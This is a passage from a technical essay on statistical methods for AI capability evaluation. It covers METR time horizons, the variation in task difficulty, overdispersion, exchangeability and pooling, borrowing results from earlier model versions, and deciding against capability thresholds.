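The scale for ability and difficulty has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the success probabilities unchanged, so an ability of 4.0 means nothing by itself, and nobody could justify a safety threshold at that value. The analyst has to tie the scale to something outside the results.

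### Human time as the outside measure

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. It pays software engineers to make timed attempts at each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the version that Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed, those measurements were missing or unusable, so an expert's estimate is used instead. An AI model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time of tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing, and its 80% time horizon is defined the same way for an 80% chance.

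A time horizon of four hours therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI model can work unaided. METR corrects this misreading on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR also cautions there that the human completion times are probably too long, because the people who attempt the tasks have less context than professionals doing similar work in their own jobs.

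Barry (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a research note for METR, sets out the curve behind the published figures. For one AI model and a task with human time t, it is

logit(p) = β (log h − log t)

which is the Rasch subtraction with difficulty fixed entirely by human time. The parameter h is the 50% horizon, because the logit is zero when t = h. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logit of 0.8 is log 4, so the 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers:

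80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

An AI model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes if β = 2, 15 minutes if β = 1 and 6 minutes if β = 0.6.

METR estimates h and β separately for each AI model by maximum likelihood, so one AI model's results do not affect another's curve. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, which keeps large families from dominating. It computes confidence intervals by resampling families, then tasks within them, then runs. The intervals are wide. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (Kwa, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa says he does not know whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

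The definition also depends on the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian state it for a task distribution, the population from which the evaluator drew the suite, and the same AI model would have a different horizon on a different population. METR (2026) reports in *Time Horizon 1.1* that when it replaced its first suite with a revised one, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Horizons differ even more between domains, and Kwa estimates that those on visual computer-use tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than those on software tasks.

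Some outside measures of difficulty don't predict AI success. Kwa recalls that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and an AI model's success at it, although price should roughly track the hours of work. Human time is a good measure for METR's software tasks because it predicts which of them AI models fail. An evaluator would have to check that it also does so for hacking or laboratory tasks before using it there.

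An evaluator without human completion times can use difficulty levels assigned by the test designers. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025), by the security company Irregular, proposes plotting success rates against these levels and finding the level at which the curve crosses a preset rate, such as 10%. This gives one number for a risk assessment, but its meaning depends on the designers' judgement that each level is harder than the one below.

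### Difficulty that human time does not capture

Two tasks that each take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI model. METR's curve has no term for this difference, but Nguyen and Fithian built statistical models that include one. They started from a simplification of METR's curve that Barry had already tried, in which all the AI models share a single slope β. It predicted unseen results better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures, so they used it as their baseline.

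Their first change replaces log human time with a flexible curve, f, that can bend but never turns downwards. All 26 AI models share the curve, so f describes how human time translates into difficulty for AI models in general. Their second and fuller statistical model also gives each task a latent difficulty of its own:

difficulty of task = f(log human time) + family effect + task effect

The family and task effects have means of zero and spreads estimated from the data. They have the same role as the between-task spread in partial pooling, except that a task's estimated difficulty now shrinks towards the difficulty expected for its length instead of the average of all tasks. If a task looks surprisingly hard on a few runs, its estimate moves back towards those of other tasks that take people about as long.

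The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. On METR's suite, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for an AI model than one that takes 3 minutes. A jump in the 50% horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller gain in ability than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. For six AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the new estimates differ substantially from METR's, and some lie outside METR's 95% intervals.

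Nguyen and Fithian cross-validated the predictions by task family. They split the 79 families into five groups and predicted each group using statistical models fitted on the other four, so that no prediction could benefit from a near-copy of the task. They scored the predictions in four ways, including the squared error of the predicted probability, under each of the three weightings of tasks and families, giving 12 measures. Both of their statistical models had better point estimates than the baseline on all 12.

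The gain, however, comes largely from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly of the GPT-4 era. For most individual AI models, the interval around the improvement includes zero. For the strongest ones, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so a developer testing a new AI model with a horizon of many hours would get about the same answer from either.

Whether difficulty has a flat stretch is unsettled. *BRIDGE* (2026) fits a two-parameter item-response model to results from several benchmarks and finds that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. It uses this relationship to infer, from AI results alone, how long tasks on a new benchmark would take people. That inference would fail on a flat stretch, where equally difficult tasks could take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes. The two findings could both be correct, since the benchmarks differ.

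The curve could bend again for tasks longer than those in METR's suite. Nguyen and Fithian note that nothing guarantees the straight part will continue past about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in their data. METR has since added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

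### Overdispersion

In METR's data, an AI model's runs on a given task all pass or all fail 83% of the time, compared with about 60% that would be expected if runs were independent. Latent difficulty explains only part of this gap. It captures tasks that are easier or harder for every AI model than their length suggests. But one AI model can also pass every run of a task while another of equal ability fails every run, and a single difficulty value for the task cannot reproduce that.

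Results are overdispersed when they vary more than the binomial distribution allows. Nguyen and Fithian handle overdispersion with the same kind of Beta layer that HiBayES uses. Their layer has one parameter, ρ, which is the correlation between two runs of the same AI model on the same task.

A made-up case shows the size of the effect. Suppose that ability and difficulty predict a success probability of 0.5, and the AI model makes eight runs:

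| Correlation between runs (ρ) | Chance that all eight runs agree | Variance of the number of passes, relative to independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 75% | 6.6 |

The last column is 1 + (n − 1)ρ for n runs. Dividing the eight runs by this value gives the equivalent number of independent runs, which is 1.8 when ρ = 0.5 and 1.2 when ρ = 0.8. An analysis that ignored overdispersion would treat all eight as independent. The Beta layer corrects for this automatically, so it gives little extra weight to pairs with many repeats.

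The researchers add that an analyst who wrongly treats the runs as independent may still estimate the average success rate at each task length well. The errors would mainly be in the stated uncertainty and in the weight given to heavily repeated tasks. A decision rule based on the probability of exceeding a threshold is reliable only if that uncertainty is right.

Their statistical model is hierarchical, but they do not fit it with full priors. They use maximum likelihood, which finds the abilities, slope, curve and spreads that make the observed results most probable, and then hold those values fixed. They apply Bayes' rule only to individual tasks, where each difficulty is an average over the possibilities that remain given the fixed values. This gives better point estimates of the time horizons, but no posterior for a horizon, and so no probability that an AI model has passed, say, eight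 hours. Holding the fitted spreads fixed would also make any such probability look more certain than it should, as fixing the concentration κ did in the six-task example.

They rescaled the abilities from the latent-difficulty model, which have no unit, to fit METR's horizons as closely as possible. The match was almost perfect (R² = 0.996), and visibly closer than the match between METR's horizons and their own recalculated horizons. METR fits its straight-line curve to an AI model's results at every task length, so a flat stretch in the middle has little effect on it as a measure of general ability, but does distort the conversion into minutes. If the curve really bends, METR's chart ranks AI models and shows the gaps between them well, but the minutes on its axis are only roughly right.

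### A typical task and the average over all tasks

When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, "80% success on 30-minute tasks" can mean either success on a typical task, which is the success probability on a task of average difficulty for its length, or average success, which is the mean success probability over all tasks of that length.

Take three made-up tasks at every length: an easy one, a typical one and a hard one. Suppose the AI model has an even chance on the typical task at 80 minutes, and its logit rises by 1 each time the length halves. On the easy task its logit is always 3 higher, and on the hard task 3 lower. Its success probabilities are:

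| Human time | Easy task | Typical task | Hard task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 minutes | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 31 minutes | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| 11 minutes | over 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.80 |

At 50% the two definitions give the same horizon, because the success rate on the easy task is as far above 50% as the rate on the hard task is below it. At 31 minutes the success rate on the typical task is 80%. There is little room above 80%, so the rate is only 19 points higher on the easy task but 64 points lower on the hard task, and the average is 65%. The average reaches 80% only when tasks are as short as 11 minutes. The same AI model therefore has an 80% horizon of 31 minutes by the first definition and 11 minutes by the second, and more variation in difficulty would widen the gap.

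Below 50% the order reverses. The AI model in the example has a 10% chance of success on a typical task of about 6 hours, but its average success rate doesn't fall to 10% until tasks take about 20 hours, because the easier tasks raise the average. An evaluator who used a 10% success rate, as in Irregular's example, and looked only at typical tasks would understate what the AI model can do, which is a worse error than overstating it when the capability is dangerous.

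Nguyen and Fithian average the success probability over the full estimated spread of difficulties for a new task from a new family, then find the human completion time at which this average equals 50% or 80%.

### Two Bayesian reanalyses that disagree

Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a Bayesian item-response model to METR's data. Each task has a discrimination and a difficulty. Difficulty rises linearly, on average, with the log of the time the task takes humans, plus a random part. An AI model's ability depends on its release date, plus its own random part. Moss tried four shapes of growth over time, found that all four fitted about equally well, and concluded that METR's data are not enough to tell exponential growth from something faster.

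The random part of difficulty was large. A task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard for an AI model as one that takes a person 4.7 times as long. With this much variation, the two definitions of the 80% horizon give very different estimates. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss obtained 21.1 minutes for a typical task and 0.8 minutes for the average over all tasks, while METR had reported about 15 minutes. He argued that the average is the one that matters in practice, and that METR overstated the 80% horizon by roughly a factor of ten because it ignored variation in difficulty.

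In the discussion under the post, Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, described his own Bayesian version. He also defined the horizon by average success, but his 80% horizons for recent leading AI models were about twice as long as METR's. His 50% horizons were often somewhat longer too, though mostly within the uncertainty.

So two Bayesian analyses with the same stated target give estimates on opposite sides of the published figure. For the newest AI model on Moss's chart, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, a commenter from METR gave METR's 80% figure as 42 minutes and read Moss's as about 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for the average. If Barry's doubling held for that AI model, his average would be about 84 minutes, roughly 17 times that 5-minute figure. The comparison is loose because Barry used METR's first task suite and Moss used the revised one.

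The METR commenter replied that METR's curve is closer to the average definition than to the typical one, because the fit at one hour includes every run at every task of about that length, including the hard ones. Barry agreed. When difficulty varies, a curve without a term for that variation comes out flatter, and a flatter curve has a shorter 80% horizon. In the three-task example, a curve fitted to the last column would be much less steep than one fitted to the typical task. Moss accepted that he had been wrong to call METR's figure typical. He still doubted that it matches the average, which he thought requires calculating over the spread in difficulty explicitly, and suggested that it might be something else entirely.

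That removes his explanation for why METR's figure was too high, but his own average remains far below METR's. Barry's best guess at the reason was that some tasks had no measured human times. If nobody completes a task, or nobody tries, a researcher estimates how long it would take, and those estimates are noisy. Barry had heard that about 60% of the estimates fell within a factor of three of the measured time, for tasks that had both. Measured times were also scarcest for the longest tasks, which matter most for strong AI models. Only about 5 of the 30 longest had one.

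Moss's analysis uses a single spread of difficulty for all tasks, so it counts an error in an estimated time as a real difference in difficulty. Suppose a researcher estimates one hour for a task that would take a person six. AI models fail it, and the statistical model treats it as an unusually hard one-hour task. This widens the spread, which lowers the average 80% horizon for every AI model. Barry treated tasks with estimated times separately from those with measured times, and calculated horizons only from the measured ones. Moss, who had used the data as METR published them, agreed that this difference could plausibly explain part of the gap.

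Noise in the human times probably does not explain all of the unexplained spread. In his later research note, Barry puts the standard deviation of an estimated time at 1.05 on the natural log scale, where Moss's factor of 4.7 corresponds to 1.55. The ratio of their squares implies that noise accounts for a little under half of the unexplained variance for tasks with only an estimated time. Most tasks have measured times, which are less noisy. Korenblit, a data-science undergraduate, later added a layer to the statistical model for errors in human times. When he raised the assumed error of the estimated times to match Barry's 60%, the results changed little.

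The remaining differences may come from the priors, the version of the suite or the treatment of discrimination. Outsiders could not trace them because Barry had shared a chart and a description of his analysis, but not yet a version they could run. Moss published his code, but he let AI coding tools choose his priors and did not test how sensitive the results were to them. He expected this to matter little with so much data. But he also wrote that if human times were modeled properly, with only one published figure per task, the 80% horizons would depend heavily on the prior, and that they probably already did.

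The disagreement is partly about what to estimate. Barry's horizon is for tasks whose length someone has measured, while Moss's is for tasks with the lengths METR recorded, including wrong guesses. Both use an average success rate of 80%, so an analysis plan that specified only that would allow either.

### The shape of the curve

A third source of disagreement is the shape of the curve. This matters most for the newest AI models, which pass so many tasks that few long ones remain to constrain the curve. Shortly after METR corrected an error in its fitting procedure, Barry examined this for Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon on METR's suite.

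METR's curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail them. These failures are so improbable under a steep curve that fitting them flattens the whole curve. Barry first replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with passes. This could only improve the model's record, but its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

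Kwa had described how the same weakness affects the 80% horizon, which he called something of an afterthought. METR's curve has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon is not an independent estimate, and it can fall when an AI model improves on tasks it rarely completes.

Barry then fitted several alternatives to the original results. One kept a single slope for all AI models. Another capped success at 99.5%, to allow for a small chance of failure at any task, and a variant of it added a Beta layer with a fixed correlation of 0.1 between runs. Others used S-shaped curves with thicker tails, minimised squared error instead of maximising likelihood, or followed a local average with no fixed formula. For Claude Opus 4.6, horizon estimates from the reasonable versions varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. Most of these versions shortened the 50% horizon and lengthened the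 80% horizon. The choice generally mattered less for other AI models.

To compare the alternatives, he took each pair of an AI model and a family, refitted the curve without that AI model's runs in that family, predicted the missing results, and scored the predictions by squared error and likelihood. The single shared slope did best on both. He had also tried pulling the separate slopes towards their average, and the predictions kept improving as the pull grew stronger. A shared slope is the limit of this shrinkage. There are too few data to show how the slopes of individual AI models differ, so estimating them separately adds more noise than information. Nguyen and Fithian later found the same advantage for a shared slope with their own scores.

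The test is limited for long tasks, where it matters most, because it averages errors over all families, long and short, and no task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours. Curves that predict equally well over the whole suite can still differ near its upper end, where a 12-hour horizon lies. Several of Barry's alternatives performed about as well as METR's curve but produced different horizons for Claude Opus 4.6.

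He nevertheless considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, and almost all of his alternatives stayed within METR's wide confidence intervals. In one of his checks, for example, leaving out the 34 of METR's 228 tasks that are public cut the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks, on which the model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

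Barry also tried to remove the effect of noise in the human times by adding extra noise in stages, recording how the horizons shifted, and extrapolating back to no noise. With METR's standard curve, this cut the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised its 80% horizon by 9%. The 50% horizon fell because the longest recorded times are disproportionately overestimates, so an AI model that completes those tasks receives credit for more difficulty than they have. After the correction, four different curves gave 50% horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, much closer together than before. Barry warns against relying on these numbers, since extrapolating to less noise than the data contain is speculative.

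In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results and included people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out. The confidence intervals of the horizons widened by 14%. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas Barry's correction lowered them. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation. Moss's estimate of the doubling time, 4.3 months, also agreed with METR's.

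An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels out of a growth rate, but it still affects the result when a developer compares one AI model's horizon with a capability threshold set at a fixed number of hours.

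## Exchangeability: when tasks or model versions may inform one another

Partial pooling lets the results on one task change the estimate for another. An evaluator can justify this only by judging the tasks exchangeable, which means that, before the results, nothing known marks one task as different from the others. In exact terms, a set of quantities is exchangeable if reordering their labels leaves their joint probability distribution the same. For the success probabilities of k tasks,

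P(p_1, p_2, …, p_k) = P(p_π(1), p_π(2), …, p_π(k))

for every reordering π of the numbers 1 to k. The condition describes what an evaluator knows about the tasks, so two evaluators with different knowledge can reach different judgements about the same suite.

Exchangeable quantities need not be independent. Suppose an AI model attempts one task repeatedly, and an evaluator places a uniform prior on its success probability. The first run has a 1/2 chance of passing. The next run's chance is 2/3 after a pass and 1/3 after a fail, so each result changes what the evaluator expects. But the runs are still exchangeable because their order makes no difference. For example, a pass followed by a fail has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, as does a fail followed by a pass. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, points out that this kind of dependence lets a researcher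 learn from experience. If an evaluator treated the mean and spread of success probabilities across a group of tasks as known, the results on five tasks would give no information about the sixth.

The same paper explains a theorem by Bruno de Finetti that connects exchangeability to the statistical models in this field. If an infinite sequence of passes and fails is exchangeable, its probabilities are the same as if someone had drawn a success probability p from some distribution and then made independent runs with that p. Anyone who judges the runs exchangeable is therefore committed to some prior for p, though the theorem does not specify which one. *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications* (Bernardo, 1996) extends the idea to related groups of observations, where it leads to hierarchical models.

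### Exchangeable tasks can be very different

Exchangeable tasks also need not be similar. In 1972 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected to an exchangeable prior for schools because records showed that schools differ widely. Gelman (2022), in *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling*, replies that Kempthorne was wrong to take "exchangeable" to mean "identical". Exchangeable tasks can range from trivial to impossible, as long as the evaluator cannot tell in advance which are which. Pass counts of 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 in ten runs per task do not by themselves refute exchangeability, because a group with a large spread will sometimes produce them.

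Gelman adds that pooling corrects itself to some extent. Unrelated quantities are usually far apart, so the model estimates a large spread and shrinks the estimates very little. This works less well for a small suite, since six tasks give little information about the spread.

When the evaluator knows something that separates the tasks, that knowledge belongs in the statistical model. Quantities that do not seem exchangeable may become so once the analyst conditions on all the available information (UC Irvine lecture slides, 2019). Nguyen and Fithian do this for METR's software tasks by conditioning on the time humans take. A two-minute task and a ten-hour task are not plausibly exchangeable, but an analyst can treat the difficulty that human time leaves unexplained as exchangeable. An evaluator of hacking tasks could use the task family, the number of steps or an expert's difficulty rating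 in the same way.

One commenter on Gelman's post calls exchangeability a choice about which information to use. He treats all the randomised trials in a large medical database as exchangeable, but once he knows that a trial is in phase 2, he can compare it with only the other phase 2 trials. Another commenter warns that assuming exchangeability also means ignoring order. If an AI model fails twelve runs and then passes twelve, an exchangeable analysis makes the same prediction for the next run as if passes and failures had alternated. In a capability evaluation, such a pattern could mean that someone changed the agent's tools halfway through, which an analyst would miss without looking at the order.

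### An ability confined to one task

The main objection to pooling is that it can mask a real ability. Suppose the AI model that passed one task eight times in ten really is good at that task and poor at the other five. With a group mean μ of 0.25 and a concentration κ of 10, partial pooling lowers the estimated pass rate on that task from 0.80 to 0.53. If that task is the one that matters for safety, the analysis has hidden the result the evaluation was meant to find.

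Drug researchers met this problem in basket trials, which test one drug on patients with different cancers that share a molecular feature. *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials* (2020) describes the conventional hierarchical model, in which the log odds of response for all cancer types come from one normal distribution. Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2015), in *Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata*, warn that this model can shrink the estimates for extreme groups too much. Their alternative, EXNEX (exchangeability–nonexchangeability), specifies in advance that each group either shares the common distribution or has its own prior, and the results update the probability of each possibility.

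The eight-pass task shows how this works:

1. Write down two possible priors for its success probability. "Drawn from the group" is Beta(2.5, 7.5), the shared distribution with μ = 0.25 and κ = 10. "On its own" is Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior.
2. Give each a prior weight of 0.5.
3. Calculate how probable eight passes in ten runs are under each. The answers are 0.0073 for the group and 1/11, or 0.091, for the task on its own.
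4. Divide each probability by their sum. "On its own" now has a weight of 0.091 / (0.091 + 0.0073), or about 0.93.
5. Average the two estimates, which are 0.53 for the group and 9/12, or 0.75, for the task on its own. The result is about 0.73.

Applied to every task, the same steps give:

| Passes in ten runs | Probability if drawn from the group | Probability if on its own | Final weight of "on its own" | Estimate, group only | Estimate, mixture |
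|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.137 | 0.091 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 1 (two tasks) | 0.207 | 0.091 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.210 | 0.091 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.174 | 0.091 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.0073 | 0.091 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

The mixture barely changes the ordinary tasks and largely frees the exceptional one.

This calculation still slightly favours the group, because the mean of 0.25 includes the eight passes. The other five tasks have a pass rate of 7/50, or 0.14. With that mean and the same κ, eight passes have a probability of only 0.0012 under the group, the weight of "on its own" rises to 0.99, and the estimate becomes 0.75. The exception also distorts the other tasks' estimates. Without it, the group-only estimate for the task with no passes falls from 0.13 to 0.07. A full analysis would avoid using the task's data twice by estimating the group's mean and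 spread together with the weights.

The estimate also depends on the prior weight. *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* repeats advice to fix it at 0.5 for every group before the trial, because researchers rarely have strong information about exchangeability. For a suite of tasks, however, this means expecting half the tasks to be exceptions. With a prior weight of 0.1, the eight-pass task would have a final weight of 0.58 and an estimate of 0.66. The lower prior weight is easier to defend in a large suite, because about one task in a hundred drawn from this group would pass eight or more runs without being an exception.

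The evidence for EXNEX comes from medicine. Neuenschwander and colleagues report two case studies, with three and four patient groups, in which the method borrowed less for extreme groups. They also found that it inflated the false-positive rate less than standard exchangeability did, but they say that its priors are harder to specify and require a good understanding of the context. *Analyzing Basket Trials under Multisource Exchangeability Assumptions* (2019) describes a related method that estimates, for every pair of groups, whether the two may inform each other. With six tasks there are fifteen such pairs, which is a lot to learn from sixty runs.

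The analyst can also protect exceptional cases from too much shrinkage by changing the shape of the group distribution. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Pérez, 2026) illustrates this with baseball data from 1970. Roberto Clemente had a batting average (the share of turns at bat that produce a hit) of 0.400 after his first 45 turns. The standard method shrank that to 0.290, but he averaged 0.346 over the rest of the season. A normal group distribution pulls every player the same fraction of the way to the mean, however unusual he is. The paper instead uses distributions with heavier tails, which make extreme values less surprising. The pull has an upper limit with a double exponential distribution, and it fades away with a Cauchy distribution as the player's average moves further from the group mean.

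Their 80% prediction intervals included Clemente's final average, which the standard ones missed, and their total squared error was lower. The same data also show why shrinkage is useful. The players with the next three highest early averages, 0.378, 0.356 and 0.333, finished at 0.298, 0.276 and 0.222. Of the four with the best early averages, only Clemente stayed far above the group's mean of 0.265. An evaluator who exempted every high-scoring task from shrinkage would be right about any task that, like Clemente, really was exceptional, but would overestimate most of the others.

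### Borrowing from an earlier version

Developers often test a new version of an AI model on the same tasks as the old one. The old results are tempting evidence, especially when runs are expensive and the old version has many of them. EXNEX as Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed it uses only the groups in the current trial, according to *Incorporating historic information to further improve power when conducting Bayesian information borrowing*, which studies how to add earlier data. The standard tool for earlier data is the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000. *Generalized Power Priors for Improved Bayesian Inference with Historical Data* (2025) gives its definition, which in the notation used here is

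prior for p ∝ (probability of the old results given p)^a × initial prior

The discount a lies between 0 and 1. At a = 0 the analyst ignores the old results, and at a = 1 each old run counts as much as a new one. For passes and fails, the discount simply multiplies the old counts. With a uniform initial prior, k_0 passes in n_0 old runs and k passes in n new runs, the posterior is

Beta(1 + a·k_0 + k, 1 + a·(n_0 − k_0) + n − k)

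Suppose the old version passed 4 of 40 runs at a task and the new one passes 6 of 10. With the discount a = 1, the posterior mean for the new version is 11/52, or 0.21. At a = 0.1, the forty old runs count as four and the mean is 0.46. At a = 0, it is 0.58. Depending on the discount, the new version's estimated pass rate is between about two and six times the old version's observed rate of 0.10.

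An analyst can derive the discount from how much versions tend to differ. *ANPP* (2024) describes work by Chen and Ibrahim that ties a to the variance between groups in a hierarchical model. A rough version of the link is easy to state on the logit scale. Let V be the squared standard error of the old version's logit and δ the typical difference between the logits of successive versions. The discount that gives the old data the right amount of influence is then about

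a = V / (V + δ²)

For 4 passes in 40 runs, V is about 0.28, so a = 0.1 corresponds to a δ of about 1.6 logits, which would raise a success probability from 10% to 35%. The jump in the example, from 10% to 60%, is 2.6 logits.

The analyst can also give a its own prior and update it on the results. The new version's 6 passes in 10 are about 60 times as probable under a = 0 as under a = 1. An analyst who had considered a = 0, 0.1 and 1 equally likely would now give them probabilities of 67%, 32% and 1%, and estimate the new version's success probability at 0.54. If the new version had instead passed 1 run in 10, exactly the old rate, that result would have been only about four times as probable under a = 1 as under a = 0, so agreement provides weaker evidence about a than conflict does.

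*The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) cites a proof that this lopsidedness occurs in a broad class of statistical models, where a learned discount collapses to zero under any discrepancy between old and new data but fails to converge to 1 when the two are fully compatible. In a safety evaluation, borrowing too little is usually less harmful than borrowing too much. When a developer has results from several past versions, the R package *hdbayes* (2025) lets the analyst set a separate discount for each, so that a version from two years ago can count for less than last month's.

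A robust mixture prior applies the idea of an exception to old data. It combines a prior built from the old results with a vague one. When new results contradict the old, the vague part takes over. *Informing the Borrowing Process for Dose‐Finding Trials* uses such a mixture for the link between dose and side effects in two patient populations, an earlier one and a new one, and lets the data shift the weights between the two parts. For the two versions of the AI model, the mixture is half Beta(5, 37), which is the old version's posterior, and half Beta(1, 1). These are the estimates for the new version after three possible results:

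| New version's passes in ten runs | Old runs in full (a = 1) | Power prior (a = 0.1) | Robust mixture | New runs alone (a = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

With 6 passes in 10 new runs, the old results have a weight of under 2%, and the mixture gives the same estimate as the new runs alone. With 1 pass, the old results agree better with the new ones and have a weight of 79%. Pooling all the runs would then cut the posterior standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.04, and the mixture gets part of that gain. The mixture is weakest in the middle row, at 3 passes. That result is about equally probable under both halves of the mixture, so the estimate is 0.24, while the new runs alone give 0.33. A robust mixture therefore guards well against a sudden leap, but it partly hides moderate improvements, which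 are common between versions.

### Versions come in order

Cancer types in a medical trial have no natural order that would suggest in advance which will respond best. AI models, however, can be ordered by release date, and later ones are usually more capable. An evaluator therefore has reason to expect the newest version to be the strongest before seeing any results, so the versions are not exchangeable. A plain average over earlier versions will tend to underestimate the newest one's capability.

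According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, the length of the cyber tasks that leading AI models complete with 80% reliability (their time horizon) had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If releases arrive one doubling time apart, the horizons of the last three models are a half, a quarter and an eighth of the next model's expected horizon, and their average on a log scale is a quarter of it. An analysis that pulled the new model's estimate towards that average would therefore tend to make it too low.

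A trend over release date does better because it moves the centre of the prior over time. But AISI's trends also underestimated progress. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Over six months, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by 1.7 and the faster one by 2.4. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they are an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

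Checks on the old data had not indicated this. The February doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single AI model AISI left out, so no one release determined the fit. A trend can be stable under such a test and still fail to predict the next release. AISI says the fitted curve is not a prediction.

The prior would also have mattered most for these two models. Mythos Preview passed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 passed five of the six on every attempt, although the test limited them to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text that models process) per task. The longest task is 12 hours. Results like these rule out low horizons but provide little information about how high the horizon is, so the upper end of a posterior would come mainly from the prior. If the prior followed the old trend, it would pull the estimate down, and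 the data would do little to offset it.

Even two checkpoints of the same AI model (saved states from different stages of its training) may not be exchangeable. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, one of AISI's simulated network attacks, in 3 of 10 attempts. No AI model had completed it before. As a hypothetical, if the earlier checkpoint had failed all ten of its attempts, fully pooling the two would put the newer one's success probability at 0.18 under a uniform prior. Its own runs alone would put it at 0.33.

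Making the trend more flexible has limited benefit. The four trend shapes that Moss fitted to METR's data in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* agree about the past but give different forecasts. The average date at which the 50% horizon reaches one month is September 2028 with exponential growth and November 2027 with one faster-than-exponential curve. The forecasts would differ much less for a release a few months away, which is all that a prior for the next version needs. A bend in the trend is harder to handle. When Moss added METR's older data, the trend had a visible kink that a single smooth curve did not fit well.

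Evaluators can avoid most of this by borrowing information about the tasks but not about the new AI model's ability. In Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model, the AI models share the task difficulties, but each has its own ability parameter with no prior linking it to the others, and the fit does not use release dates. The estimate for a strong new AI model can therefore be far above those for its predecessors. The earlier results still help estimate its ability, because passing a task that every earlier AI model failed is evidence of high ability. Nguyen and Fithian also point out that, because the fit leaves out release dates, the exponential growth on the time-horizon chart comes entirely from the data. If the fit had pulled each AI model towards a trend, the chart could not serve as independent evidence for that trend.

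Sharing task difficulties across model versions also relies on an exchangeability judgement, because it assumes that tasks that were hard for older AI models are hard for the new one. According to *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong post, most people score almost perfectly on abstract-reasoning puzzles and close to chance on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. No single ability scale fits both groups, so the index uses four skill axes. A new version trained heavily on hacking could differ from its predecessors in a similar way: some tasks that were hard for earlier versions could become easy while its other abilities stay about the same. Pooling difficulties would then overstate how hard those tasks are for the new version, and their estimates would again need an allowance for exceptions.

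## Deciding by the probability that a threshold is exceeded

A posterior describes what the results imply about an AI model's ability, but a developer with a capability threshold has to decide whether to add safeguards. The exceedance probability links the two. It is the posterior probability that the estimand, the exact quantity the analysis sets out to estimate, is above the threshold. With θ for the estimand and T for the threshold,

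exceedance probability = P(θ > T | results)

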